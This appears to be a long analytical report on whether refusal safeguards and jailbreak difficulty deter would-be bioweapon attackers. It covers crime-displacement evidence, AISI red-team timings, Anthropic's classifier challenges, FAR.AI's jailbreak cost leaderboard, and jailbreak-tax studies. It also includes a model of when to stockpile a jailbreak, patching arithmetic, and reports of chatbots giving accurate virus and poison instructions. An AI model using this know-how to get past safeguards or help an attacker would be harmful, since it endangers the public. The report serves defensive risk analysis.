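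Clymer and colleagues call their own uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that it is usually still better than none. They deal with the uncertainty mainly by choosing cautious values, but the overestimates multiply. If a developer sets five uncertain inputs three times too high, its estimate comes out 243 times too high. They warn that this amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies needlessly. Using best guesses avoids the exaggeration, but the developer can then no longer say that the true risk is very probably below its threshold.

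## Do would-be attackers give up when the cost rises?

Righetti assumed that half of the people still trying drop out each time the required effort doubles. Nobody can test this directly on people who want to commit mass murder. The evidence comes from other harmful acts that were made harder, and from the few groups and individuals who have sought weapons capable of mass killing.

### Britain's gas supply and the suicide rate

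The best evidence that an obstacle can stop even strongly motivated people comes from public health. Domestic gas in Britain was toxic until suppliers gradually made it safe in the 1960s and 1970s. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept increasing in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975, so annual suicides by gas fell by nearly 2,300, while those by all other methods rose by fewer than 300. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that blocking one opportunity need not lead people to switch to another, even when they are deeply motivated.

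Later work weakened this conclusion without overturning it. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, re-examined 1950 to 1975 and attributed only part of the decline to the safer gas supply. Among women and younger men, a rise in deaths by one other method partly offset the fall, though the study found no immediate increase in the remaining methods. Scotland and the Netherlands also made their gas non-toxic, with a smaller effect on their overall suicide rates. Either suicide was rising there for unrelated reasons, or some people had turned to other methods.

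The gas case is a poor guide to people who plan a weapon. Clarke and Mayhew saw suicide as an act people choose when their moral restraints weaken and they have a means that is neither too difficult nor repugnant. If they have no such means at that point, the moment may pass. A weapon project lasts for weeks or months, so anyone who gets far into one has a motive that survives ordinary second thoughts. The new gas supply also reached every home and residents could not get around it, whereas a jailbreak restores what a refusal safeguard withholds. The comparison best fits chatbot users who are briefly angry, and they were never very likely to carry out an attack.

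### Crimes that moved and crimes that stopped

Ordinary crime offers many more cases. Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, the approach behind the friction view. The evaluations included more than 570 checks for displacement, and two reviewers independently judged whether each result was consistent with it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, while 27% showed the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell at places, times or targets that the measure did not cover. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the two effects, when crime did move to nearby places, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction the measure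 had achieved.

In one of the Center's examples, Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, and cheque fraud fell sharply with no sign that fraudsters had switched to other crimes. Some people want AI companies to adopt similar identity checks.

The reviewers' figures are weaker evidence about changes of method than about changes of place. Nearly half of the checks looked for crime moving to another area, and only 49 looked for offenders changing tactics, which is the closest equivalent to rewording a prompt. Displacement can also go unmeasured, because offenders may move to a district that collects no data or to a crime that victims rarely report. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing therefore treats the percentages as a general guide.

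The Center also says that casual offenders tend to give up, while highly motivated ones are more likely to find another crime than to stop. It says offenders prefer targets and tactics close to those they already know, so a casual shoplifter will probably not travel to a distant supermarket if the local one hires a guard. But switching to another chatbot takes minutes and requires the same skills. The 26% figure therefore probably greatly understates displacement among people refused by one AI model, provided another model can give the same help.

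### Hijackers and metal detectors

Airports in the United States began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before then, there had been more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that the number dropped immediately by almost 11 a quarter and stayed down.

The economist William Landes found in 1978 that there were far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports installed metal detectors. Walter Enders later looked at other kinds of terrorism as well and found that other attacks had replaced hijackings roughly one for one, as the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* recounts. An AI company that counts only the misuse of its own model would likewise miss any attackers who switch to other means.

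*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) uses quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how policies changed each type of attack, with a statistical model that allows the types to influence one another. Sandler reports that, in their estimates, airport metal detectors led to 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but also to almost 12 more hostage-takings away from planes and seven more assassinations. That is a net increase of about five attacks a quarter, not counting threats, which fell. Stronger security at American embassies reduced attacks on diplomatic targets from about eight a quarter to just over three, but terrorists assassinated more diplomats and soldiers outside the protected buildings.

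Other researchers have found broadly the same pattern, but are less certain about the total number of attacks. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about six per period, other attacks rose by about seven, and the combined number did not change significantly. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Public Safety Canada notes that the review also found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure.

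Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied only the terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports introduced metal detectors. After the detectors made such attacks much harder, these groups used some other kinds of attack, target and weapon more often and others less often.

The metal detector studies are the closest evidence from outside biology to the case that worries critics of the friction view, a small, committed group with a plan. The terrorist groups in these studies had political aims that outlasted any one setback, and some of their members were ready to die. Sandler argues that slightly higher risks don't deter such people, and reports that tougher American laws passed in 1984 had no detectable effect on terrorism against American targets. Terrorists also learned from media accounts how others had got past the detectors, much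 as people copy a posted jailbreak.

What attackers switch to matters as much as whether they switch. Sandler accepts that security is worthwhile if it diverts terrorists to attacks that kill fewer people. By that standard, a refusal safeguard would succeed if it led a group to abandon a pandemic weapon and use guns, because the group could still kill people but not millions. If the group took the same question to a rival chatbot instead, the safeguard would have achieved almost nothing. We cannot predict from the 1970s studies which would happen, because nobody then could choose between several equally good routes to a mass-casualty weapon.

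Most terrorists already use simpler methods. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in September 2026, compared two attackers. One, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The other, a leading American biological weapons researcher, killed five with anthrax letters in 2001. If difficulty did not influence terrorists at all, more of them would presumably have tried to get deadlier weapons.

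### Aum Shinrikyo and the barrier of skill

Aum Shinrikyo is the best documented example of a group that did try. The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with the sect's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, drew on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

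In 1990, sect members released large amounts of material that they hoped would spread a deadly toxin, but it harmed nobody. They tried a different agent in 1993 and failed again. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never obtained a dangerous organism, and that several other obstacles would probably have stopped it even if it had.

Repeated failure did not persuade Aum to give up violence, and the sect kept pursuing biological weapons for several years. It pursued chemical weapons at the same time and eventually switched to them. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Like the hijackers, Aum responded to difficulty by changing methods, and its new method killed far fewer people than the apocalypse it wanted would have.

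Fear of the police changed Aum Shinrikyo's plans sooner than failure did. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. According to one senior member, the sect expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and it did not revive the biological work until 1992. It also avoided ordering organisms from legitimate collections, apparently because it feared investigators could trace the orders. One eccentric sect is weak evidence, but its behaviour suggests that identity checks, log review and DNA screening might affect a committed group even when tedious obstacles would not.

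Skill seems to have been a greater barrier than money. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. Richard Danzig, the former Navy Secretary who led the Center for a New American Security's study of Aum, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained person making a chemical weapon can follow a recipe, according to the center's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

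Other well-funded groups also made little progress. Bergen writes that the Islamic State once ruled more people than live in New York City but produced only weak chemical weapons. He doubts that a lack of education explains this. Of 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks on Western targets, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject.

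### Whether written instructions can replace practice

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that developers give tacit knowledge too much weight in their safety assessments, which gives them a false sense of security. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses, to identify the elements that make a technical project succeed. They argue that a language model can put those elements into words.

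They also talked with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that all three gave accurate instructions for producing a live virus, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The Norwegian case is weaker support for this than it first appears, because making explosives is chemistry, and Danzig thought a recipe could be enough for chemistry. The description fits Anders Breivik, whose manifesto, Bleek notes, also promoted biological weapons. No evidence emerged that he had obtained any or could make them. He may never have tried, so the case doesn't prove that making them was too difficult for him, but his success with explosives is not evidence that an amateur can make biological weapons.

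The conversations with the models are more relevant, but they show only that a model can describe the work correctly to people who know enough to check the description. Laboratory trials would be needed to test whether a novice could carry it out. Aum's experience is also an imperfect guide, because it dates from the 1990s, when nobody could send an adviser a question at each stage and get an answer within seconds. A model that coaches someone through the work might convey some of what earlier researchers called tacit knowledge, if much of that knowledge is really small corrections that nobody had written down.

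The dispute affects how much friction can achieve. If hands-on skill remains essential, Anthropic's expectation that a novice benefits most from advice throughout a project is plausible. But if good written instructions are enough, one successful session with a jailbroken model could supply most of what the attacker lacks.

### People who asked chatbots about weapons

In July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, beginning in the summer of 2025. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) attributes the story to current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, and to policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons. This matters for catastrophic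 misuse because poisoners usually target only a few people.

Some users got the information they asked for. Experts in biology and terrorism read some of the conversations and judged the information "dangerously accurate", according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow some of the answers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the users to the authorities.

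The users' intentions are mostly unknown. Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account of the investigation, reports that people put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to the article, the *Journal* could not tell whether they wanted a weapon or were testing the chatbots' limits. One person who had asked about a poison then reportedly mentioned wanting to kill their parents, an apparent threat of murder but not of mass murder.

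None of this tests whether friction works. The users who received answers had met little friction, and a suspended user might have lost interest, opened another account or moved to a different chatbot. To find out, a company would have to count how many people stop after a refusal and how many rephrase the question or return under another name. Even then, it couldn't track anyone who left for a competitor. Persistence is also an ambiguous sign of bad intent, because Anthropic found that working scientists had persisted in getting around its biology safeguards too.

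OpenAI's own reports on misuse are more direct evidence than newspaper accounts, but they are selective, because the mix of cases partly reflects what is easy to find and what the company chooses to publish. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (dated October 2025 by Gülen (2025) in *This is the kind of request that gets you banned by OpenAI*) describes accounts with suspected links to the Chinese government whose users asked for help designing tools to monitor social media. OpenAI based the study on a selection of the activity it had identified and banned, and called it a "limited snapshot". A later report covered influence operations and fraud, including a fake dating service that probably cheated hundreds of Indonesian men a month, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*.

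Interviews can reach people whom a company's logs would not identify. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University spoke to 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, for a study published in July 2026. Bergen reports that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that Islamic State members had trained them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but the training matters to the friction view because a group that teaches its members to use AI can also teach them a shared jailbreak.

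### Why a quiet record proves little

Catastrophic attacks are so rare that their absence is weak evidence of safety. Righetti put the yearly risk of a large deliberate epidemic at 0.15% without AI help and about 1% with an unguarded AI system that greatly helps novices. The chance of eighteen months without an attack is 99.8% at the lower risk and 98.5% at the higher one, so such a period gives almost no reason to prefer one estimate to the other. It would take about 300 years without an attack to rule out a 1% yearly risk with 95% confidence, and AI systems would not stay the same for that long.

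A lack of attacks also does not show whether people gave up or never tried. If five people a year seek help with a weapon and each has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance of a year without an attack even if the safeguards stop none of them.

Attempts can also remain hidden, as Aum's did. The authorities did not notice its releases in 1990. In 1993, neighbours of a sect building complained of a foul smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. An investigator searching the public record in 1994 would have found no biological terrorism by Aum.

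Some attackers may also be waiting. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix, so somebody with a good one may save it for a more capable model. The argument comes with a simple model. Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months in which its chance of still working falls by half. Let τ be the number of months in which AI capabilities double, and suppose that each doubling adds as much value to a working jailbreak as it has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

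*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)

After Δ months, waiting another month raises the value of a working jailbreak by a proportion of about 1/(τ + Δ) and lowers the chance that it works by a proportion of about (ln 2)/*h*. The best time to use it is when these are equal, which gives Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. With that value, the attacker does better by waiting whenever the half-life *h* is longer than about three months.

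| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | none | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

For comparison, the essay cites an estimate that secret software exploits last a median of about five years before someone else finds and discloses them. Jailbreaks probably don't last as long, because developers often replace models and retrain classifiers. Anthropic claims it can often adjust its classifiers within ten days, but that applies only to jailbreaks it has found. If a group has never used its jailbreak on a hosted model, the company can't detect it from use, though someone else may discover the same flaw.

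The essay considers it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, though this is a guess. It also suggests that many capable attackers have not started looking for jailbreaks because current models are too weak to be worth the effort. Both ideas fit a patient criminal organisation or a government better than a novice with a grudge, who probably copies whatever jailbreak is available and uses it the same day.

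The assumption that value grows steadily with capability fits money-making crime, where a better model lets criminals steal more. For a group that wants one particular weapon, a model may be nearly useless until it can help with the hardest step, and further improvement may then add little. Such a group would have no reason to reveal its jailbreak until a model reached that point, and would then have no reason to wait. A developer could therefore see only weak attacks on its current model and face much stronger ones soon after releasing the next.

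## How much effort current safeguards demand of attackers

Whether a would-be attacker gives up depends partly on how hard the safeguards are to bypass. Testers can measure this for people like themselves by timing how long a skilled team takes to jailbreak a model or by adding up what the attempt costs. Their results range from a jailbreak in ten minutes to more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, and much of the variation comes from differences in the subject, the company and the design of the test.

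### What AISI timed

AISI's red team has tested safeguards for most of the leading developers. An expert looks for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that makes the model comply with a high proportion of harmful requests, and AISI counts the hours the expert works before finding one. Xander Davies, who leads the team and gave the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, looks for attacks that keep working over many exchanges.

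For every system it tested up to December 2025, AISI had found an attack that bypassed the safeguards. The effort required rose 40-fold between two of those tests, both on biological misuse, from ten minutes to over seven hours.

The two times measure somewhat different things, because the expert in the ten-minute test found and applied a public attack, while the expert in the seven-hour test had to invent a new one. If somebody had already published the second jailbreak, copying it might also have taken minutes. The improvement is still real, because the first company had not blocked a publicly known attack, and the second had blocked the ones that would have saved the testers time.

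Seven hours is about one working day. Under Righetti's pattern, half of the people still trying drop out each time the effort doubles, so an extra day would deter only about 4% of people whose project otherwise takes a month. Safeguards this strong therefore mainly deter people who would need much longer than an expert to find a jailbreak, or who could never find one. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours but gives no figure.

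Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric". A team that has already beaten a similar system has a head start, and one success does not show how long the next expert would take.

### Subject, company and access

The same team's times vary almost as much between subjects and companies as they did over those six months.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
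| One model, other harmful subjects against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Protection differs between subjects because companies build some safeguards, such as separate classifiers, for only one kind of misuse. Subjects with few innocent uses may also be easier to protect without blocking honest users. Davies thinks this explains why a company can report strong protection on the day it releases a model while people on social media post the model's offensive answers. The company's figures cover a narrow set of biological requests, and the posts are usually about something else.

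According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, since anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its refusals and switch off its classifiers.

The US Government Accountability Office's covert test, published in November 2026, fits this pattern. Its investigators obtained an attack plan from each of four consumer chatbots in under 12 hours, but they asked about explosives and the electrical grid, as Homeland Security News Wire reports, not biology, where companies have spent most on protection. The 12 hours also include writing a whole plan, so they are not comparable with AISI's times.

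Protection against cyber misuse may be improving. In spring 2026, Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. That is close to the time needed for biology in 2025, and much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for subjects other than biology. But he did not list those subjects, and the tests used different models.

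### Investment, not capability

More capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly better than less capable ones in AISI's analysis of a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. AISI compared each model's resistance to a selection of the attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097). When Davies began this work, some people expected jailbreaks to die out as models became clever enough to recognise a user's intentions.

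GPQA is a flawed measure of capability, as Davies said. The competition also covered many kinds of harmful request, so the result does not rule out a stronger link in one subject. However, capability is unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference between two leading systems released six months apart. Davies credits companies' targeted spending on separate classifiers and extra training against jailbreaks. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the classifier monitoring it is much less capable.

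If Davies is right, the next generation of models will not necessarily be safer. A company that neglects safeguards can release a very capable model that takes minutes to jailbreak, but companies can also choose to do better, and some have. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called the improvement "a really positive story" in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Davies was more guarded. His team devised more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improved, and he thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

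### The record of classifier defences

Anthropic has published more than one round of results for its classifiers, so readers can follow one defence over time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, in which one classifier read requests and another read answers. Anthropic tested 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Claude's own training stopped 14% of them, and adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95%.

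Anthropic also offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use one jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from an early prototype of the system. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody won the prize. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

The 339 participants in the public challenge of February 2025 spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Four of them obtained answers to all eight questions, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case, and the other two used methods that did not qualify. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

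An attacker only needs the answers, whether or not the method counts as universal, and by that standard four people beat the system in a week. However, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout that week. It said that in normal operation it would investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the system if it found a weakness.

The second generation, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026, works in two stages. A simple program called a probe first checks the model's activations during every conversation. The model computes these activations anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. Suspicious conversations go to a stronger combination of the probe and a separate classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without itself refusing anyone. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional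 Classifiers*, the probe and the classifier also catch different attacks, which makes them more useful together than two classifiers trained alike.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the accompanying paper, defines as a method that consistently extracts highly detailed answers to all the target questions. An intermediate design that read requests and answers together more than halved successful attacks but required about 50% more computing, so most of the later work went into reducing that overhead. This system adds about 1%, down from 23.7% in the first generation, and blocks fewer harmless requests, so computing overhead is a weak reason for a company to leave its models unprotected.

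Testers found no universal jailbreaks in 1,700 hours with the second generation, but this is weak evidence of progress. If they still found them at the 2025 challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in that time would be e^(−1,700/3,700), or about 63%. The rate of lesser failures is more informative. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or about 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate of any system Anthropic had tested.

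Total hours are also a poor guide to how long one attacker needs. Participants in the public challenge spent 3,700 hours in total, or about 11 each, but the four who succeeded spent an estimated 50 each. Nobody knows how many of the others would have succeeded in 50 hours. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The price of a jailbreak

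FAR.AI measures effort in money, which makes companies easier to compare. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models under identical conditions. For each model, they calculated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given subject.

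Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every subject tested, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding an attack on Grok for cybersecurity alone cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would probably cost more than $14,000. Some of the successful attacks on the weaker models used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

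These estimates are low for a skilled attacker and possibly high for an unskilled one. The toolkit does not learn from partial successes as a person would, and on some models expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks and describes its results as a lower bound. But an attacker without the toolkit would first have to build something similar. Other testers did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

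The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who works alone with less than $30,000, could afford even $14,000. But that would be a large part of the budget, and the novice would also have to know how to spend it.

FAR.AI, Anthropic and AISI use different tests of whether an attack succeeds. FAR.AI requires answers to at least three quarters of the requests in a subject, Anthropic requires detailed answers to all of them, and AISI requires a high rate of compliance. An attack that gets answers to eight questions in ten would be universal under FAR.AI's test but not Anthropic's. Figures for newer models are even harder to compare with these. Gray Swan's November 2026 figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are success rates per attempt, and converting them into hours or dollars requires knowing how quickly attackers improve.

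### Discovery cost and use cost

Almost all of these figures measure the cost of discovery, which somebody has to pay once for each new jailbreak. Every attacker who then uses the jailbreak also pays a cost of use, which includes getting hold of it, opening an account and adapting it to each question. If discovery costs *D*, use costs *U* and *N* attackers share the jailbreak, the average cost per attacker is

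*D*/*N* + *U*

If a jailbreak takes *D* hours to develop and *U* hours for each person to use, *N* attackers who share it spend an average of *D*/*N* + *U* hours each. A lone attacker spends *D* + *U* hours, and the average approaches *U* as *N* grows. With *D* at 50 hours and *U* at one hour, a lone attacker spends 51 hours, while 100 people who share the jailbreak spend an average of an hour and a half each. Doubling *D* to 100 hours nearly doubles the lone attacker's work but adds only half an hour for each member of the group.

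Like Anthropic's scale, the Frontier Model Forum's draft rating scheme scores the two separately, each from zero to three, and uses both to judge how likely misuse is, according to Tom's Hardware.

AISI's ten-minute test comes closest in this evidence to measuring *U*, because the attack had already been published. But it timed an expert, and a novice might need longer just to recognise that a published attack suits the model they are using.

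Some jailbreaks are also hard to use once found. The borderline jailbreak in Anthropic's challenge needed substantial changes for some questions, and its finder could get past the last question only by supplying parts of the answer, which a person who did not know the answer could not have done. A developer can raise *U* further with identity checks and account bans, which affect people who copy a jailbreak as well as those who find one.

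### Patching speed

When a developer patches a jailbreak, attackers who still need help must find another. Suppose someone needs help throughout a two-month project, each new jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, and the developer patches it ten days after the attacker starts using it. The attacker needs six jailbreaks, which take 300 hours to find, or nearly two months of full-time work. If the developer patches each one after five days, the attacker needs 12 jailbreaks and 600 hours, which is more than one person working full time can do in two months. If the developer never notices the first jailbreak, 50 hours are enough.

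This assumes each jailbreak is as hard to find as the first. If a patch blocks only one version of an attack, and the attacker can produce another version in two hours, six jailbreaks take 60 hours instead of 300. Blocking the whole method therefore helps much more than releasing a patch a little sooner.

People who wait for others to publish jailbreaks are limited instead by how often a working one is available. If new jailbreaks become public at random times, on average every *G* days, and each works for *L* days, then at least one is available for a fraction 1 − e^(−*L*/*G*) of the time.

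| Average gap between public jailbreaks | Patched after 1 day | Patched after 5 days | Patched after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 30 days | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 100 days | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures can be compared with Anthropic's hopes of patching jailbreaks within one to ten days and having a public one available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If patches take ten days, staying within one day in ten means that a new public jailbreak can appear only about every 95 days. If patches take one day, a new one can appear about every nine or ten days. A company that cannot make jailbreaks rare can therefore partly compensate by patching them quickly, though this helps little if attackers can get the answers they need in one day.

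Some companies seem to patch slowly, judging by the weakest models. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found was to a known class of attack that already had defences, some of them in use at rival companies.

### Who learns of a jailbreak first

A developer can only patch a jailbreak it knows about, so how long a jailbreak lasts depends heavily on who finds it and whom they tell. If a researcher reports it privately, the developer can patch it before anyone else uses it, and the researcher's 50 hours of work save attackers no time. If the researcher posts it online, anyone can use it without spending time on finding it until the developer patches it.

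AISI reports its findings to the companies and works with them on fixes. Outside researchers do not always have that option, and AI Frontiers argues that developers must provide reporting channels for them. Anthropic also pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, so someone who finds one and cares only about profit might make more by reporting it than by selling it, depending on what a criminal buyer would pay.

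FAR.AI's public ranking puts pressure on the companies at the bottom, but it also shows attackers where to start. IFP raised the same objection to lists of DNA suppliers that screen orders. The Government Accountability Office withheld its prompts and did not say which company's chatbot produced which plan, so readers can't copy the attacks, but customers also can't tell which chatbot was weakest.

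Outside testers need access to a model to find its jailbreaks. In September 2026, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, and press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October, Britain's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If AISI loses access to some models, American testers and the companies may still find the same jailbreaks, but fewer people will be looking for them before attackers find them.

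## How much a jailbroken model still helps

The hours and dollars that testers report measure how hard it is to get an answer from a guarded model, not how good the answer is. A safeguard that attackers can beat might still protect people if jailbroken answers were too poor to use, or if novices could not put good answers into practice. Researchers have tested both possibilities since 2025, and there is now much less reason to expect jailbroken answers to be too poor to use.

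### Measuring the loss with harmless questions

The jailbreak tax, the loss in quality that a jailbreak itself causes, is hard to measure on dangerous questions. Judging whether weapon instructions are correct takes rare expertise, and outside researchers usually can't see how the same model would answer without safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using questions with known answers, including school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They recorded how many a model got right, made it refuse those subjects, and then jailbroke it and marked its answers. Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

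tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

Here *B* is the accuracy of the unrestricted model, and *J* is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it agrees to answer. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. *J* leaves out refusals, so the tax is separate from the attack success rate. The two had no clear relationship, and attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes.

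The jailbreak that did the most damage, out of eight, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, but a few barely reduced it, so the loss came from particular attacks and not from the safety training. The wrong answers could look convincing. In one example, a model correctly solved a word problem about cargo. After the researchers reworded the problem to be about drug smuggling and jailbroke the model, it explained its working in detail but answered 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20.

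Most of these tests used refusals that the researchers had added themselves. For a more realistic test, they reworded mathematics questions until Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse them. The largest loss in that test was 26%. They also found that larger models lost about as much as smaller ones.

### Newer models lose less

A year later, four Anthropic researchers reached the opposite conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's live safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result. The table shows averages over the five sets.

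| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy when jailbroken | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 84% | 76% | 8% |

The average performance loss from jailbreaking was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, a setting where the model reasons at length before answering. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at that setting beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on every question set and came close to an ordinary Opus 4.5 on most. An attacker who suffers the average loss therefore gets roughly the help that an honest user got from a slightly older model. This loss protects people only while the older model is too weak to be dangerous.

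Most of the remaining 7.7% comes from one set of questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, where accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. On the other four sets, the average loss was about 3.5%. Across all the models, accuracy fell more on questions that required a lot of reasoning than on questions that mainly required recall. Zhu and colleagues had only five sets to compare, so they call this pattern suggestive.

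Most of the 28 jailbreaks in the average rarely got past Anthropic's current classifiers, so how much they reduce accuracy hardly matters to an attacker. One attack, the automated one that AISI announced in February 2026, combined a high rate of evasion with a small loss of accuracy on all three classifier-protected models. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers and reduced accuracy by about 2% on Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. The closest competitor evaded the classifiers 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some elaborate jailbreaks also got through fairly often but reduced accuracy by about a third.

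The two studies probably reached different results on capability because they tested different attacks. Nikolić and colleagues used some attacks that rewrote the question heavily, and a more capable model cannot recover information lost in the rewriting. They also tested models from 2024. But both studies found some attacks that barely reduced the model's performance, and an attacker who can choose will prefer those. Someone who copies whatever jailbreak is available may do worse.

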